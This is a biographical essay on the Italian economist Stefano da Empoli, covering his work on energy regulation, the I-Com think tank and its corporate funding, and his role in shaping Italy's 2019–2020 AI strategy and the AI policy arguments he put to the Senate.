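# Stefano da Empoli: economist, founder and president of the think tank I-Com

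## Education, teaching and early work on energy policy

Stefano da Empoli is an Italian economist who teaches at Roma Tre University and has spent most of his career on regulation, first of energy and later of digital technology. (The writer Giuliano da Empoli is a different person.) Since 2005 he has led I-Com, the Istituto per la Competitività, a think tank in Rome and Brussels that works on competitiveness and innovation policy. People listen to economists with this background on artificial intelligence because it raises questions their field has studied for decades, such as how much power a few suppliers should have over everyone else and what it costs firms to comply with rules. Compliance costs became a pressing issue in Europe with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

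### Rome, Turin, Virginia

Da Empoli studied economics at La Sapienza in Rome from 1992 to 1997 and graduated with top marks and honours. He spent the next year in Turin on the master's course at Coripe Piemonte, a consortium for research and training in economics. From 1998 to 2000 he was at George Mason University in Virginia, where he took an MA in economics and worked as a teaching and research assistant. His CV, from about 2019, lists no doctorate.

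George Mason University is home to the Center for Study of Public Choice, which began at the University of Virginia in Charlottesville and moved to Virginia Tech before settling at George Mason. Public choice is the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. Da Empoli (2023), in *Il viaggio intellettuale di Domenico da Empoli*, a profile of the economist who did much to bring the school to Italy, explains that American economists of the early 1960s usually pictured policymakers as servants of the collective interest who maximise social welfare. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), assumed instead that a politician maximises his own utility, just as a consumer does, and that this utility may consist of re-election, power or wealth. People call this approach the "Virginia School" to distinguish it from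 the Chicago School, which shares its classical liberal outlook but pays less attention to institutions.

Da Empoli's 2023 profile strongly suggests that he sympathises with what he was taught on his two-year master's. He credits three Italian scholars of the late nineteenth century, Mazzola, Puviani and De Viti De Marco, with having the idea first, though without Buchanan and Tullock's formal models. Italian universities had forgotten the three by the 1960s, which he blames on Catholic moralism and Keynesian influence. He also thinks the evidence has largely confirmed an old fear that giving Italian local governments new powers would raise the overall tax burden. Given these views, he is likely to ask what the staff of any new public body stand to gain from it.

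### An economist in a law department

Back in Rome, da Empoli was a research fellow in Roma Tre's law department in 2001–2002. He then taught industrial economics there, mainly antitrust and regulation, and later economic policy and political economy. He also spent a year at the University of Teramo and taught on postgraduate energy courses.

His curriculum vitae gives his rank as *professore aggregato*, a title for university researchers who teach, which an English reader could easily mistake for associate professor. Under the Italian university law of 2010, as reproduced by the Università di Firenze, a researcher who teaches a course holds the title for that academic year and keeps it through any study leave taken the year after. The underlying post is *ricercatore universitario*, university researcher, which ranks below associate and full professor. Università Roma Tre's *Giurisprudenza*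 (2023), the official file on the law degree for 2023–24, lists da Empoli in that grade, one of only two researchers among 44 teachers. The footnote to his own 2023 article gives the same rank, in political economy. Bocconi University's *Stefano Da Empoli*, a short profile, calls him "Professor" of political economy and economic policy, which overstates his grade but gives the correct subjects.

He is still at Roma Tre, where the law department lists him as teaching *Economics of Digital Competition and Innovation*, a course in English, in 2026–27. Its subject is very different from electricity, but the reasoning is closer to that of his energy work than the titles suggest, and is easier to see in the energy work.

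### What regulators of networks do

From 2002 to 2005 da Empoli was scientific director of the energy policy observatory at the Einaudi Foundation, which bears the name of the liberal economist Luigi Einaudi. Energy policy is wider than regulation. De Vincenti, in *Economia della regolazione*, warns against a definition of regulation so broad that it swallows most of public finance, and keeps subsidies and tax incentives apart from it as separate instruments. Within regulation he distinguishes the rules that bind everybody and make markets work at all, starting with property rights. An electricity tariff is a much more specific thing, since it tells one company what it may charge. (The AI Act, which covers suppliers and users of AI across the economy, is nearer to the general kind.)

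Such specific rules exist because of natural monopoly. An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, if C(q) is the cost of producing quantity q, then C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) for any split of the output the market demands.

A hypothetical local grid costs €100 million a year to maintain, plus €10 for each household it serves. With a million households, the total is €110 million, or €110 each. If a rival builds a second grid and wins half the customers, each company spends €105 million on 500,000 households, so the cost per household nearly doubles to €210. Without a rival, though, the owner can charge far more than €110, because nobody can do without power. But forcing the price down to €10, the cost of serving one more household, would make the company lose €100 million a year.

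So the regulator has to set a tariff close to €110, but the company knows its real costs better than the regulator does. If the regulator refunds whatever the company spends, customers never pay more than cost, but the company has no reason to save. If the regulator instead fixes the price at €110 for five years, the company keeps every euro it saves and will look hard for savings. But if its true cost was €90 from the start, customers pay €20 a year more than cost. Economists call that €20 an informational rent, because the company earns it only by knowing something the regulator does not.

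Guerriero, an economist who has studied American electricity regulation, says the textbook advice assumes a benevolent government that balances these two evils. Guerriero raises the public choice objection that, in practice, politicians design the incentive rules for electricity tariffs, and they care about company profits as much as their constituents do. The regulators who settle the details answer to particular groups of consumers rather than to society as a whole.

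Access to the network is a separate problem. The wires are a natural monopoly, but several firms can compete to generate power and sell it to households, and all of them need the wires. If the owner of the wires also sells electricity, it has a strong incentive to overcharge its competitors for access or to connect them late. A regulator can fix the price and conditions of access. It can also require the company to run the network as a separate business, with its own accounts and managers, so that favouritism is easier to spot.

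Regulation can also discourage investment. The economist Cambini points out that in regulated industries the regulator, and often not the firm, sets the economic terms of supply. The regulator tends to revise those terms over time, for good reasons such as new technology but also under pressure from companies and sometimes from the government of the day. Cambini calls this "regulatory opportunism". In the invented grid, the regulator promises a price of €110 before the company lays its cables. Once the cables are in the ground, the company cannot take them back, and a regulator who wants to please voters can cut the price to €80. A company that expects this builds less, and customers end up with a worse network than the one they would gladly have paid for.

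One remedy is to move the decision from ministers to an independent authority whose members serve fixed terms and do not depend on the next election. Italy created one for electricity and gas under a 1995 law and another for communications in 1997. A decade later the arrangement was already under review. *Il sistema di regolazione dei servizi a rete* (Napolitano, 2006), a paper for a working group on the liberalisation of utilities, opens with the "limits and contradictions" of the system. It then covers how authorities choose their commissioners, how they are financed, how courts review their decisions and how they deal with politicians. Giulio Napolitano is listed as a full professor in the same Roma Tre staff list as da Empoli, so the subject was under discussion in the department.

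Regulators' independence has never been complete. Bruti Liberati, in *Regolazione indipendente e politica energetica nazionale*, finds two trends that partly contradict each other, especially in energy. Legislators have strengthened independent regulation, while governments have reasserted their role in guiding and planning the sector. There is a respectable case for the governments, because whether a country should burn more gas or import less of it is a political choice, and voters can remove a minister but not a commissioner. Cambini makes the case against them, arguing that investors will not trust commitments that a minister can break.

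### The 2005 article

Da Empoli's main academic piece from these years, "The Regulatory Management in the Energy and Electronic Communications Sectors: Towards Institutional Convergence?" (2006), compares how the state regulates two of these industries. It appeared in the *Journal of Public Finance and Public Choice* (n. 1-2/2005). Domenico da Empoli had founded the journal in 1983, under the name *Scelte pubbliche*, to connect the Italian tradition in public finance with the new American theories. Buchanan, Ronald Coase and George Stigler all wrote for it.

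The title's question was a good one in 2005, because the two industries had started from the same place and were changing at different speeds. Costa (2012), in *Regulation of Electronic Communications*, describes how competing private providers replaced governments that had supplied telephone services directly to their citizens, with regulators to promote competition. Costa divides the European story into three phases, the most important of which centred on recognising convergence.

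 Telephone calls, television and data had begun to travel over the same networks, and separate rules for each made less and less sense.

By 2005 EU law required communications regulators to work much as an antitrust authority does. They had to define a market, find out whether any company held significant power in it, and impose duties only on a company that did. A telephone incumbent could therefore be released from its obligations once real competitors appeared. Energy grid owners had a more permanent duty to open their networks to others on regulated terms, however much competition there was among sellers. The rules differed because mobile and cable operators can build alternatives to a copper telephone line, while almost nobody builds a second electricity grid down the same street.

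In *The Surprising Convergence of Antitrust and Regulation in Europe*, Parcu supports the idea of convergence in communications, where the rules rest increasingly on competition law principles. He adds that antitrust decisions now prescribe what a firm must do, a power that once belonged to legislators and regulators. Bruti Liberati's evidence on energy weighs against convergence, because a government that plans the sector leaves less room for a regulator who works like a competition judge. A shared method for the two industries therefore seems plausible, but identical institutions seem much less so.

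### From grids to platforms

The course da Empoli now teaches applies this kind of reasoning to companies such as search engines and online marketplaces. Università Roma Tre's syllabus for 2024–25 covers economies of scale and imperfect competition, and then network effects, which arise when a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Some of these effects work within one group, as when people choose a messaging service because their friends use it. Others work across groups, as when sellers attract buyers to a marketplace, who in turn attract more sellers.

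Like a power grid, a platform market may end up with one supplier, though the reason is that users want to be where the others are, not that a second network would be wasteful to build. The comparison has limits, since a person can easily keep two messaging apps on one phone, and a newcomer with a better product can sometimes draw users away from the old platform quickly. A regulator who treated every large platform as a power grid would risk entrenching a monopoly that might not have lasted.

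One full unit of the syllabus covers the grounds for intervention, including antitrust, privacy, intellectual property and the taxation of large technology companies. The syllabus ends with AI and its effect on platforms. In the course aims for 2026–27, Università Roma Tre asks students to weigh the benefits of regulation in digital markets against the "potential distortions" it may introduce. Setting electricity tariffs involves the same trade-off, but regulators know even less about companies' costs in digital markets.

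### Advisory posts, 2005 to 2012

Da Empoli also began advising public bodies in this period. He worked for the culture ministry in 2005–2006 and for the Senate's presidency council, which oversees the internal running of the upper house, in 2006–2007. Neither has an obvious connection with energy, and they may have wanted a general economist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compares its member countries' policies, took him on in 2008 as an expert on energy regulation. I-Com's *About us* describes his work for the Senate, the culture ministry and the OECD as "study and consultancy assignments", and also lists the Italian government's department for EU policies, companies and non-profit organisations as clients.

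In 2012 he held a post with the environment ministry and sat on a task force of Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association. According to Eurelectric's *Electricity grids* (2025), the association represents the industry in more than 30 European countries, from power generation to distribution networks and customer issues. Regulators set its members' tariffs and access terms. Economists of regulation often work for both regulators and companies, partly because only the companies have the cost data. His work with the industry is still relevant when he writes about the burden of rules on business, and economists of his own school would be the first to ask about it. When the economic development ministry named him to its expert group on AI in late 2018, he had been advising public bodies, and at times industry, for some thirteen years.

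## I-Com, the think tank he has led since 2005

Da Empoli did this advisory work while running I-Com. According to I-Com, "a group of scholars, professionals and managers" founded it in 2005. Biographies of da Empoli describe him as either the founder or a co-founder. Co-founder is probably more accurate, since I-Com also credits Franco D'Amore, a physicist who moved into energy policy, with helping to establish it.

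I-Com studies and tries to influence public policy on digital technology, energy, innovation, health and institutions. It opened its Brussels office in 2016. Its vice president, the lawyer Silvia Compagnucci, worked for Italy's communications regulator and then in the regulatory affairs department of the energy company E.ON. D'Amore is deputy vice president, and Roberto Gagliardini is secretary general and head of communications.

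I-Com is a recognised non-profit association with a legal personality separate from its members'. The Anna Lindh Foundation's *Istituto per la Competitività*, an entry in a directory of Mediterranean civil-society groups, describes how I-Com is governed. The president and the area directors form the board, which draws up the yearly budget and plan of activities. An assembly of the founding members and one representative of each supporting member then approves both. I-Com also has an external auditor and an advisory scientific committee.

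### Studies, observatories and events

I-Com produced more than 400 publications and 300 events in a little over ten years, according to the same entry. Some of its work was consulting for public institutions. For the World Bank Group, it studied how cuts to energy subsidies would affect Tunisian companies. It also taught the energy regulators of Albania, Montenegro and Serbia how EU countries link their electricity markets.

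A good share of I-Com's staff work to influence policy. A brochure the think tank published in 2017 or later lists twenty people. Six have titles in public affairs or communications and five are research fellows, though the area directors presumably do research too.

The Brussels office follows the EU's agenda closely, and I-Com publishes a yearly series of EU studies as well as shorter briefs. In the first four months of 2023, it published on political advertising, biofuels, the EU's health emergency authority and the AI Act. That range is very wide for an organisation of this size, which suggests that much of the output summarises and comments on policy, with a smaller share of original research.

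The observatories are more substantial, because they measure the same things every year. The observatory on digital networks reached its seventeenth edition in October 2025, so it must have begun around 2009. For that edition, I-Com (2025) ranked European countries on an index of broadband and digital services, on which Italy fell three places to fourteenth. The researchers also surveyed the public and counted 1,143 university courses, degrees and doctoral projects on AI in Italy.

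Newspapers were most likely to pick up I-Com's projections. I-Com calculated that, at the current pace, Italian SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises) will not reach the EU's digitalisation target until 2152. About 70% of them meet the standard now and the target is 90%, so the date implies progress of roughly 0.15 percentage points a year. At one point a year, Italy would reach the target in the mid-2040s. The projected date is so late because the last measured change was close to zero, and a single better year would bring it forward by decades.

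I-Com presents its work at events where politicians, officials and companies meet. Photographs in *Chi c'era alla presentazione del Rapporto I-Com sulla competitività del Paese* (2026) show Alberto Luigi Gusmeroli of the governing Lega party and Vinicio Peluffo of the opposition Democratic Party at the November 2026 launch of I-Com's report on Italy's competitiveness. Gusmeroli, who chaired the productive activities committee of the Chamber of Deputies, had also hosted the launch of I-Com's main recent study on AI.

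### A study of AI in small firms

That study, I-Com's *L’impresa dell’IA* (2025), is about how AI could make Italian SMEs more competitive. I-Com carried it out with TeamSystem, an Italian software company with 2.5 million customers and revenue of €1 billion in 2024.

It starts from official statistics on how many ordinary firms use AI. In 2024, 8.2% of Italian firms with at least ten workers used it, up from 5% a year earlier. The EU average was 13.5%. Small firms account for much of the gap. Only 6.9% of Italian firms with 10 to 49 workers used AI, compared with 32.5% of those with 250 or more.

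The researchers then compared firms that used AI in 2024 with firms of the same sector, size and region that did not. The firms that used AI had 12% more revenue on average. This is hard to interpret because the matching does not account for differences in management or spare cash. A well-managed firm with cash to spare is more likely to try AI early, and would probably have outsold its competitors anyway.

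I-Com's headline estimate was that Italian firms with more than ten workers would earn an extra €1,300 billion in revenue if 60% of them used at least one AI technology by 2030. It equated this with doubling their average revenue growth over the previous five years. The figure deserves some suspicion. Even if AI raised every one of these firms' revenue by the full 12%, their combined revenue would have to be nearly €11 trillion, about five times Italy's GDP, to produce a gain of €1,300 billion in one year. Company revenue does exceed GDP, because it counts a component once when the supplier sells it and again as part of the finished product, but not by that much. So the estimate must either add up several years of gains or be based on something other than the 12%.

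The survey of smaller firms is more useful. I-Com ran it with Piccola Industria, the small-business arm of the employers' federation Confindustria. Among firms already using AI, 67.4% named skills as the main obstacle, far ahead of resistance to change at 34.8%. Most respondents rated their firm's skills as poor (54.1%) or very poor (7.4%), yet only 12.4% of firms had organised any training. These ratings are self-reported, but firms have little reason to understate their skills, and the low rate of training is consistent with their answers.

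I-Com recommended simpler tax credits, training for the people who run small firms, and more help from the local centres that advise them on technology. It also wanted incentives to cover software that firms rent by subscription. Da Empoli said that Italy would not come close to its 2030 targets without public incentives and state action on skills, and called for a "positive shock" to the system. This is a fairly trusting view of the state for an economist trained in the Virginia School. In the survey, 69.3% of firms asked for tax incentives. Public choice economists would expect this, and would not take it as proof that firms need them.

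The case for training is stronger than the case for subsidised software, because an owner who does not know what AI could do for the business will get little from a cheaper subscription. Da Empoli has also co-written a practical guide to AI for firms with Luca Gatto, a manager at the export credit agency Sace. Rusconi's *Artificial Intelligence in Italian SMEs, the challenge of skills and governance* introduces the guide and similarly says that gaps in training and problems of organisation hold small firms back.

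Politicians took up the study immediately. Federico Mollicone, a deputy from the governing party Fratelli d'Italia, cited it in support of a bill on AI for small firms. Laura Cavandoli of the Lega suggested tax breaks for ready-made software and mistakenly referred to the research as a survey that TeamSystem had presented. The mistake is understandable, since TeamSystem worked on the study and sells small firms software subscriptions, which the study recommended the state help them pay for.

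### Who pays for the work

I-Com is funded by private memberships, sponsorships and consultancy. An undated Anna Lindh Foundation entry, written in 2017 or later, puts I-Com's yearly budget at €1.4 million. Its corporate supporters are easier to identify than the amounts they pay. In October 2020 its partners included Amazon, Google, Huawei, Qualcomm, the electricity company Enel and the drug makers Johnson & Johnson and MSD. Amazon, Google and Qualcomm were also among the partners of the 2025 digital observatory, along with the mobile operator Wind Tre, the fibre company Open Fiber and Inwit, which owns mobile phone towers.

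None of these lists gives amounts. Organisations that seek to influence EU institutions declare themselves in the EU Transparency Register, but since September 2021 those that register as non-commercial have not had to give a lobbying budget, as LobbyFacts' profile of another think tank, *The Lisbon Council for Economic Competitiveness and Social Renewal asbl*, explains.

This matters because I-Com writes about rules that bind its supporters. *Thinking allowed?* (2016), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes think-tank status in general as a "convenient vehicle" for lobbying. An official knows that a company's lobbyist speaks for the company, but may well take the same conclusion from a think tank as independent expertise.

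Sponsors can influence a think tank's work by paying for studies of the questions that interest them, even if they don't dictate the findings. I-Com's rules make this easy because supporting members vote on its plan of activities and it can take on work at a partner's request.

In telecoms, for example, I-Com and the consultancy Join Group run a project called Futur#Lab, whose partners in 2025 were Ericsson, Inwit, Open Fiber, Unidata and Wind Tre, according to press cuttings collected by Unidata (2025). In one of its papers that year, on links between telecoms and energy, 60% of companies complained of too few incentives, 50% of high energy costs and 40% of rules and bureaucracy. Every published percentage is a multiple of ten, so the researchers may have asked as few as ten companies. In January 2026 I-Com (2026) presented its annual telecoms report with Join Group and listed "prices too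 low" among the industry's problems. There is a serious argument for that view, because operators that earn too little will not build new networks, but customers, who were not among the project's partners, gain from low prices.

The 2025 observatory's treatment of data centres, which Amazon and Google build, raises a similar doubt. I-Com announced that public opinion was favourable, but indifference would have been a fairer summary of its survey. In it, 25.9% of people had a positive view of data centres in their area and 5.7% a negative one, while nearly half knew of none nearby and more than a fifth were not interested. At the launch, da Empoli urged local authorities to resist "minority but often vocal" opposition to data centres and 5G, within the limits of environmental and health law.

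One published criticism of I-Com concerns tobacco. The page *Institute for Competitiveness (I-Com)* on Tobacco Tactics, a website about the tobacco industry run by University of Bath researchers, records that I-Com listed British American Tobacco as a partner on 14 October 2020 but not on 3 November. Earlier that year, I-Com had urged the EU to include e-cigarettes in its plan against cancer. After a round table with members of the European Parliament in September, it recommended making smokeless tobacco more widely available.

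The timing looks bad, but Tobacco Tactics gives no start date for the partnership, so it is impossible to tell which came first. Some public health experts also favour moving smokers to less harmful products, including Clive Bates, a former director of the anti-smoking charity ASH, who spoke at the round table. Even so, a recommendation to sell more of a partner's type of product should have come with a prominent mention of the partner.

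In its *Mission*, I-Com promises "absolute independence from political parties" but makes no equivalent promise about companies. The guest lists at its events support the promise about parties reasonably well. Da Empoli's biography on the news site Formiche simply calls the think tank independent. Readers can rely on the official statistics in I-Com's reports and on most of its survey data, but should check each recommendation against the list of partners.

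### Partners abroad

In July 2017 I-Com joined the Global Trade and Innovation Policy Alliance (GTIPA), a network of 25 think tanks on five continents. The alliance wants freer trade and active government support for innovation, a position I-Com contrasts with both anti-global populism and the kind of liberalism that leaves governments no role. The *GTIPA Report* by Competere, another Italian member, adds that the alliance opposes "innovation mercantilism", meaning policies that unfairly favour a country's own firms over foreign ones. That principle suits American technology companies in Europe and Italian exporters in America equally.

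The most concrete result of these contacts is an index of regions co-written by da Empoli and published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The first edition, in November 2022, compared 96 states and regions in the United States, Canada, Germany and Italy. The second, in September 2023, covered 121 regions, dropping Canada and adding Austria, Hungary, Poland and Sweden.

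The 2023 index uses 13 indicators of the knowledge economy, globalisation and capacity for innovation. An index of this kind puts each indicator on a common scale and combines the scores into one number, so the ranking depends heavily on which indicators are chosen and how they are weighted. The 2023 index is limited to data that all seven countries publish for their regions, which excludes much of what makes a region innovative. Regions are still a sensible unit for Italy, where a national average hides the gap between north and south.

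### From energy to AI

The publications listed in da Empoli's CV begin with energy in 2002. A volume on convergence in electronic communications followed in 2008, on the same theme as his article on the two industries. In 2012 and 2013 he wrote about pharmaceuticals and health. Digital technology became a regular subject only after that, with a study of digital innovation in Italy for ING Bank in 2014 and work on 5G and the internet of things (everyday objects and machines connected to the network) in 2016.

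AI first appeared in the list in 2017, in work on big data and AI in health care, followed in 2018 by a publication on data-driven innovation and AI. So da Empoli, an energy and telecoms economist, came to AI partly through medicine. Outside I-Com, he has been vice-president of the Health City Institute. The European Public Health Association's page *Health City Institute* describes it as an independent non-profit body that studies what makes people in cities healthy or ill.

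His reasons for moving towards digital policy can only be inferred. Formiche's biography says only that his interests start from energy and other network services, with "frequent forays elsewhere". The simplest explanation is that the economics of power grids also applied to telecoms, and the data carried on telecoms networks led him to AI. Money was probably a factor too, since a think tank funded by memberships and sponsorships has good reason to study industries that are growing and facing new rules, and in the 2010s that meant technology. He had been publishing on AI for less than two years when he joined the ministry's expert group.

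## Italy's first AI strategy: his 2019 book, the expert group and the Senate hearing

When Italy's Ministry of Economic Development (MISE) began recruiting up to 30 experts for its AI strategy in September 2018, Japan, Canada and France already had national plans. According to *Ministry of Economic Development sets up two groups of experts* (Pellicanò, 2019), the ministry reserved ten places for companies working on AI, ten for research centres, academics, think tanks and public bodies, and ten for the labour market, the professions, consumers and civil society. Da Empoli presumably took one of the places for academics and think tanks.

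The group met six times between January and May 2019 and finished its proposals that July. Page 100 of MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019) lists "Stefano Da Empoli" among the members, along with the Franciscan theologian Paolo Benanti and the roboticist Giorgio Metta. The ministry held a public consultation in August and September and published the final version on 2 July 2020.

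### What the experts proposed

The proposals were written collectively, so da Empoli endorsed them but would not necessarily have written the same thing alone. The experts divided Italian AI into research, production and adoption (its use by ordinary firms and public bodies). They thought Italy was strong in robotics and industrial automation, and wanted it to concentrate on AI built into physical products. Adoption was the weak part. Only 12% of Italian firms had started an AI project, and spending on AI in 2018 was just €85 million.

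The experts were dismissive of "apocalyptic" scenarios in which machines take over the planet. In a note, they also excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) as beyond the current technological horizon. They associated AGI with a machine that develops its own consciousness, whereas most researchers use the term for a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, conscious or not. The experts' definition makes AGI much easier to dismiss. Leaving it out did little harm to a plan for small manufacturers, but just over three years later ChatGPT appeared, a single system that could draft letters, write code and answer questions about tax.

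The experts took more immediate dangers seriously, including deepfakes, discrimination by algorithms trained on biased data, and collusion through pricing software for which the companies using it deny responsibility. They also warned that firms might replace workers with AI that did the job no better, just to cut costs, and listed higher unemployment among the risks. Da Empoli was more optimistic about jobs when he spoke for himself.

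### "Last call"

His book, *Intelligenza artificiale: ultima chiamata* ("Artificial intelligence: last call"), came out with Bocconi University's publishing house in October 2019. It drew some notice outside economics, including a one-page entry in a public law journal, *Nota bibliografica su S. Da Empoli, Intelligenza artificiale* (Mocavini, 2020). Da Empoli summarised the book's argument that December in an Adecco Group interview, *The industrial challenge to artificial intelligence*. He said AI was closer to electricity than to the internet, because it would change how companies in every industry produce things. Economists call this kind of technology a general-purpose technology.

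Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. If AI works the same way, a firm that buys the software and changes nothing else will also gain little. A country would also gain more from thousands of firms reorganising than from a few firms making the software. Da Empoli therefore saw adoption, above all by SMEs, as Italy's main task.

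He thought Italian firms had five advantages. They are organised more flexibly than German firms and are very good at customising products. They are strong in selling to other businesses, where he expected most of the benefits of AI. They are used to competing and cooperating at the same time, as neighbouring firms in the same trade often do. He considered the fifth advantage, cheap access to the technology, the most decisive.

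Cheap access to AI makes more sense as an advantage for small firms everywhere than for Italy in particular, since AI costs no more in Germany. Small firms could never have afforded to build such tools themselves, and Italy has a great many of them.

The evidence since then is mixed. *Imprese e ICT* (2025), by the national statistics office Istat, shows that online sales rose from 4.8% to 14.0% of Italian SMEs' turnover in ten years, while the EU average rose from 8.5% to 12.4%. Small Italian firms can therefore overtake others once a technology is cheap and familiar, but in 2024 Italian firms were still well behind the EU average in using AI.

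Da Empoli ranked a lack of skills as the first obstacle. In his view, owners of small firms did not know what AI could do for them, workers needed retraining, and schools and universities were preparing students for the wrong jobs. He said human capital mattered "much more so than financial investments". When the interviewer asked about recent Italian labour laws and the new income support scheme, he called for a "180-degree reversal" on work, training and education.

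He seems to have been right about this obstacle. In I-Com's 2025 survey, two thirds of the firms already using AI named skills as their main problem. In *Digital, Italy lags behind and on skills it risks falling far behind*, Biondi reports another of the think tank's long-range projections, in which Italy reaches the EU target for basic digital skills in 2465. The date means that progress had almost stopped and, like I-Com's 2152 date for small firms, is not a forecast.

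### Developing AI and adopting it

On 23 July 2020, da Empoli gave evidence by video to two Senate committees holding an inquiry into AI. The transcript, Senato della Repubblica's *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2020), covers an hour of slides and questions. He based his argument on a distinction from his book between developers, who supply AI through research and production, and adopters, who make up the demand for it. Italy was mostly an adopter.

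He argued that developers would always be a small elite, while in theory every firm, even the smallest, would have to adopt AI. The two groups therefore need different policies. Research and production need large sums concentrated in a few places, which for Italy means joining European projects. Modest help is enough for adoption, but it has to be spread across many places, and the firms that need it most are the hardest to reach.

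On AI development, he cited Stanford University estimates that American companies invested $18.7 billion in AI in 2018 and Chinese companies $14.35 billion, while the five largest European countries, including Italy, invested $1.255 billion in total. I-Com's *Artificial Intelligence fit for Europe* (2021) specifies that these were the five largest EU members excluding the United Kingdom, which invested $1.27 billion. Israel invested $1.044 billion, or about $115 per person, compared with roughly $4 per person in the five EU countries.

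A few large deals in a single year can't explain an investment gap of more than ten to one. Da Empoli pointed out that Europe had more leading AI scientists than its rivals but was failing to turn their research into companies. Of 41 AI start-ups worth over $1 billion in 2019, 18 were American, 17 Chinese and only one European.

An obvious weakness of a policy centred on adoption is dependence on foreign technology, and Senator Croatti of the Five Star Movement asked whether such technology would "colonise" Italy. Da Empoli answered only indirectly, saying that Europe had no technology giants but had strengths it could use in industry and should invest more and better. His own field, economics, points to a more specific risk. A firm that has reorganised itself around one supplier's AI cannot easily leave, much as an electricity seller cannot do without the grid. The supplier may then raise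 its price, which would remove much of the advantage of cheap access. Competition between suppliers is the best protection, so an adoption policy should also make it easy for firms to switch.

He did raise competition when he spoke about plans for a European cloud (computing power and storage that firms rent over the internet). He welcomed European suppliers, as long as small firms did not end up with higher prices or worse service than non-European companies already offered. This argument is sound from the customer's side, and it was also convenient for Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services and were among I-Com's partners that October.

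### Was Italy ready?

Da Empoli was more positive about adoption. Italy came 13th of 28 in I-Com's index of how ready EU countries were for AI. It had just slipped from 24th to 25th in DESI, the European Commission's general index of digitalisation.

The two rankings differ because I-Com relied heavily on data about the adoption of technologies related to AI, as no statistics office yet had a good measure of AI use across Europe. Italian firms were close to the average on these technologies and ahead on some. Italian manufacturers, for example, used more robots than the European average, although da Empoli acknowledged that many robots contain no AI. Italy was far behind on skills, which also lowered its DESI ranking. Da Empoli warned the senators not to be too proud of 13th place, comparing it to the Roman poet Trilussa's joke that if one man eats two chickens and another eats none, they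 have eaten one each on average.

Choosing different indicators could therefore move Italy by a dozen places. I-Com's broadband index had put the country 23rd in October 2019. Italy's position in DESI improved to 18th of 27 in the European Commission's *Indice di digitalizzazione dell'economia e della società 2022* (2022), which supports some of his optimism. But a country in the middle of a readiness table should later have used AI at close to the average rate, and in 2024 Italy's rate was about three fifths of the EU's. If skills are the main obstacle, an index in which robots offset missing skills will overstate Italy's readiness.

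He also showed the senators two company surveys. Only 9% of firms in one had no plans to use AI, and about 80% in the other considered it a very important technology. He said one of the strategy's main aims should be to turn this awareness into investment. Four years later, fewer than one firm in ten used AI, so either the surveys had reached firms that were unusually interested in it or most firms had not carried out their plans.

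### Software and revenue

The most technical part of his evidence was an I-Com study of four technologies related to AI: cloud computing, big data analysis, enterprise resource planning (ERP) software and customer relationship management (CRM) software. ERP software runs a firm's internal processes, such as orders and stock, and CRM software keeps track of its customers. I-Com estimated how much more likely firms with each technology were to be in a higher revenue class than similar firms without it, controlling for sector, region and size.

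I-Com found that companies using CRM software were more likely to be in a higher revenue class than companies of similar size in the same industry and region that did not use it. Da Empoli called the results "very significant".

This does not show that the software raised revenue, and I-Com's later comparison of firms with and without AI has the same limitation. The furniture maker may have a better manager, or may have bought the software because it already had more customers than its staff could track on paper. To measure the software's effect on revenue, researchers would have to follow the same firms before and after they adopted it, or compare firms that just qualified for a subsidy with firms that just missed it.

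Another I-Com study, *La trasformazione digitale per il Made in Italy* (2020), gives a further reason for caution. It found that over three years the share of Italian companies using CRM software for marketing fell from 19% to 15%, and the share using big data from 9% to 7%. Changes in the survey may explain some of this, but firms would hardly have given up the software if it reliably brought in much more revenue.

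Da Empoli credited Italy's progress to the tax incentives of the government's Industry 4.0 programme. He said that Italian firms had innovated since the war mainly by buying machinery, and that they now bought software too. His account of the history is plausible, but using it to guide AI policy would fit poorly with his view that skills come first, because firms can get a tax break for buying software without training anyone to use it.

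### Rules for risky AI

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, an early step towards the AI Act. It combined investment (an "ecosystem of excellence") with rules (an "ecosystem of trust"). Da Empoli agreed with this approach and with the plan to regulate high-risk uses more strictly than others.

His first objection was to a clause that would let the authorities treat an application as high-risk in exceptional circumstances, even if it was not already on the list. He called this ambiguous and wanted a narrower definition. A company that develops a product under light rules may find, after spending the money, that strict ones apply, a risk that also worries investors in electricity grids. But no legislator can list every dangerous use in advance, and without such a clause the authorities would have to wait for a new law while the harm continued. Clear criteria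 and a transition period would address most of his concern without removing the power.

He also warned against much heavier duties on products with AI than on similar products without it, again out of concern for small firms. If the paperwork for a product costs €50,000, that is 5% of yearly revenue for a firm that earns €1 million but 0.05% for one that earns €100 million. The argument works well where AI barely changes the danger, as in an oven that adjusts its own temperature, but is weaker where AI creates a new danger, as in a machine that decides for itself when to stop near a worker.

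### Local hubs and a national institute

The Commission planned one innovation hub specialising in AI in each member state. Da Empoli thought one was too few for a country with as many small firms as Italy. He wanted a main hub with local branches to train managers and advise firms. They would be based in existing centres to keep costs down.

Senator Tiraboschi of Forza Italia asked why Italy should spread its money around when Germany, as she understood it, had a single AI centre. Da Empoli replied that research should be concentrated, but that small firms will not travel far for training. His answer follows from the distinction between developing and adopting AI, and it is convincing. When she asked what it would cost to close the skills gap, the obstacle he ranked first, he said I-Com had made no estimate.

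He fully supported the national research institute that the expert group had proposed. The experts envisaged a staff of about 1,000, with central laboratories and ten smaller centres linked to universities, and expected it to cost the state about €80 million a year. Da Empoli did not discuss with the senators how such a large body would be kept to its purpose, a question that an economist trained in public choice might have asked.

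The government kept much of this in its *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale*, dated September 2020, and credited the experts' report as essential background. It made AI adoption by firms a priority and promised particular attention to the smallest. It kept the institute, but with seven specialised centres instead of ten and no stated budget of its own. The plan for an innovation hub closely matches da Empoli's testimony, with local branches, use of existing centres, and training and advice for SMEs. He may have influenced that plan, but 29 other experts had also advised the ministry. The government set a target of €2.5 billion in public investment for 2021–2025.

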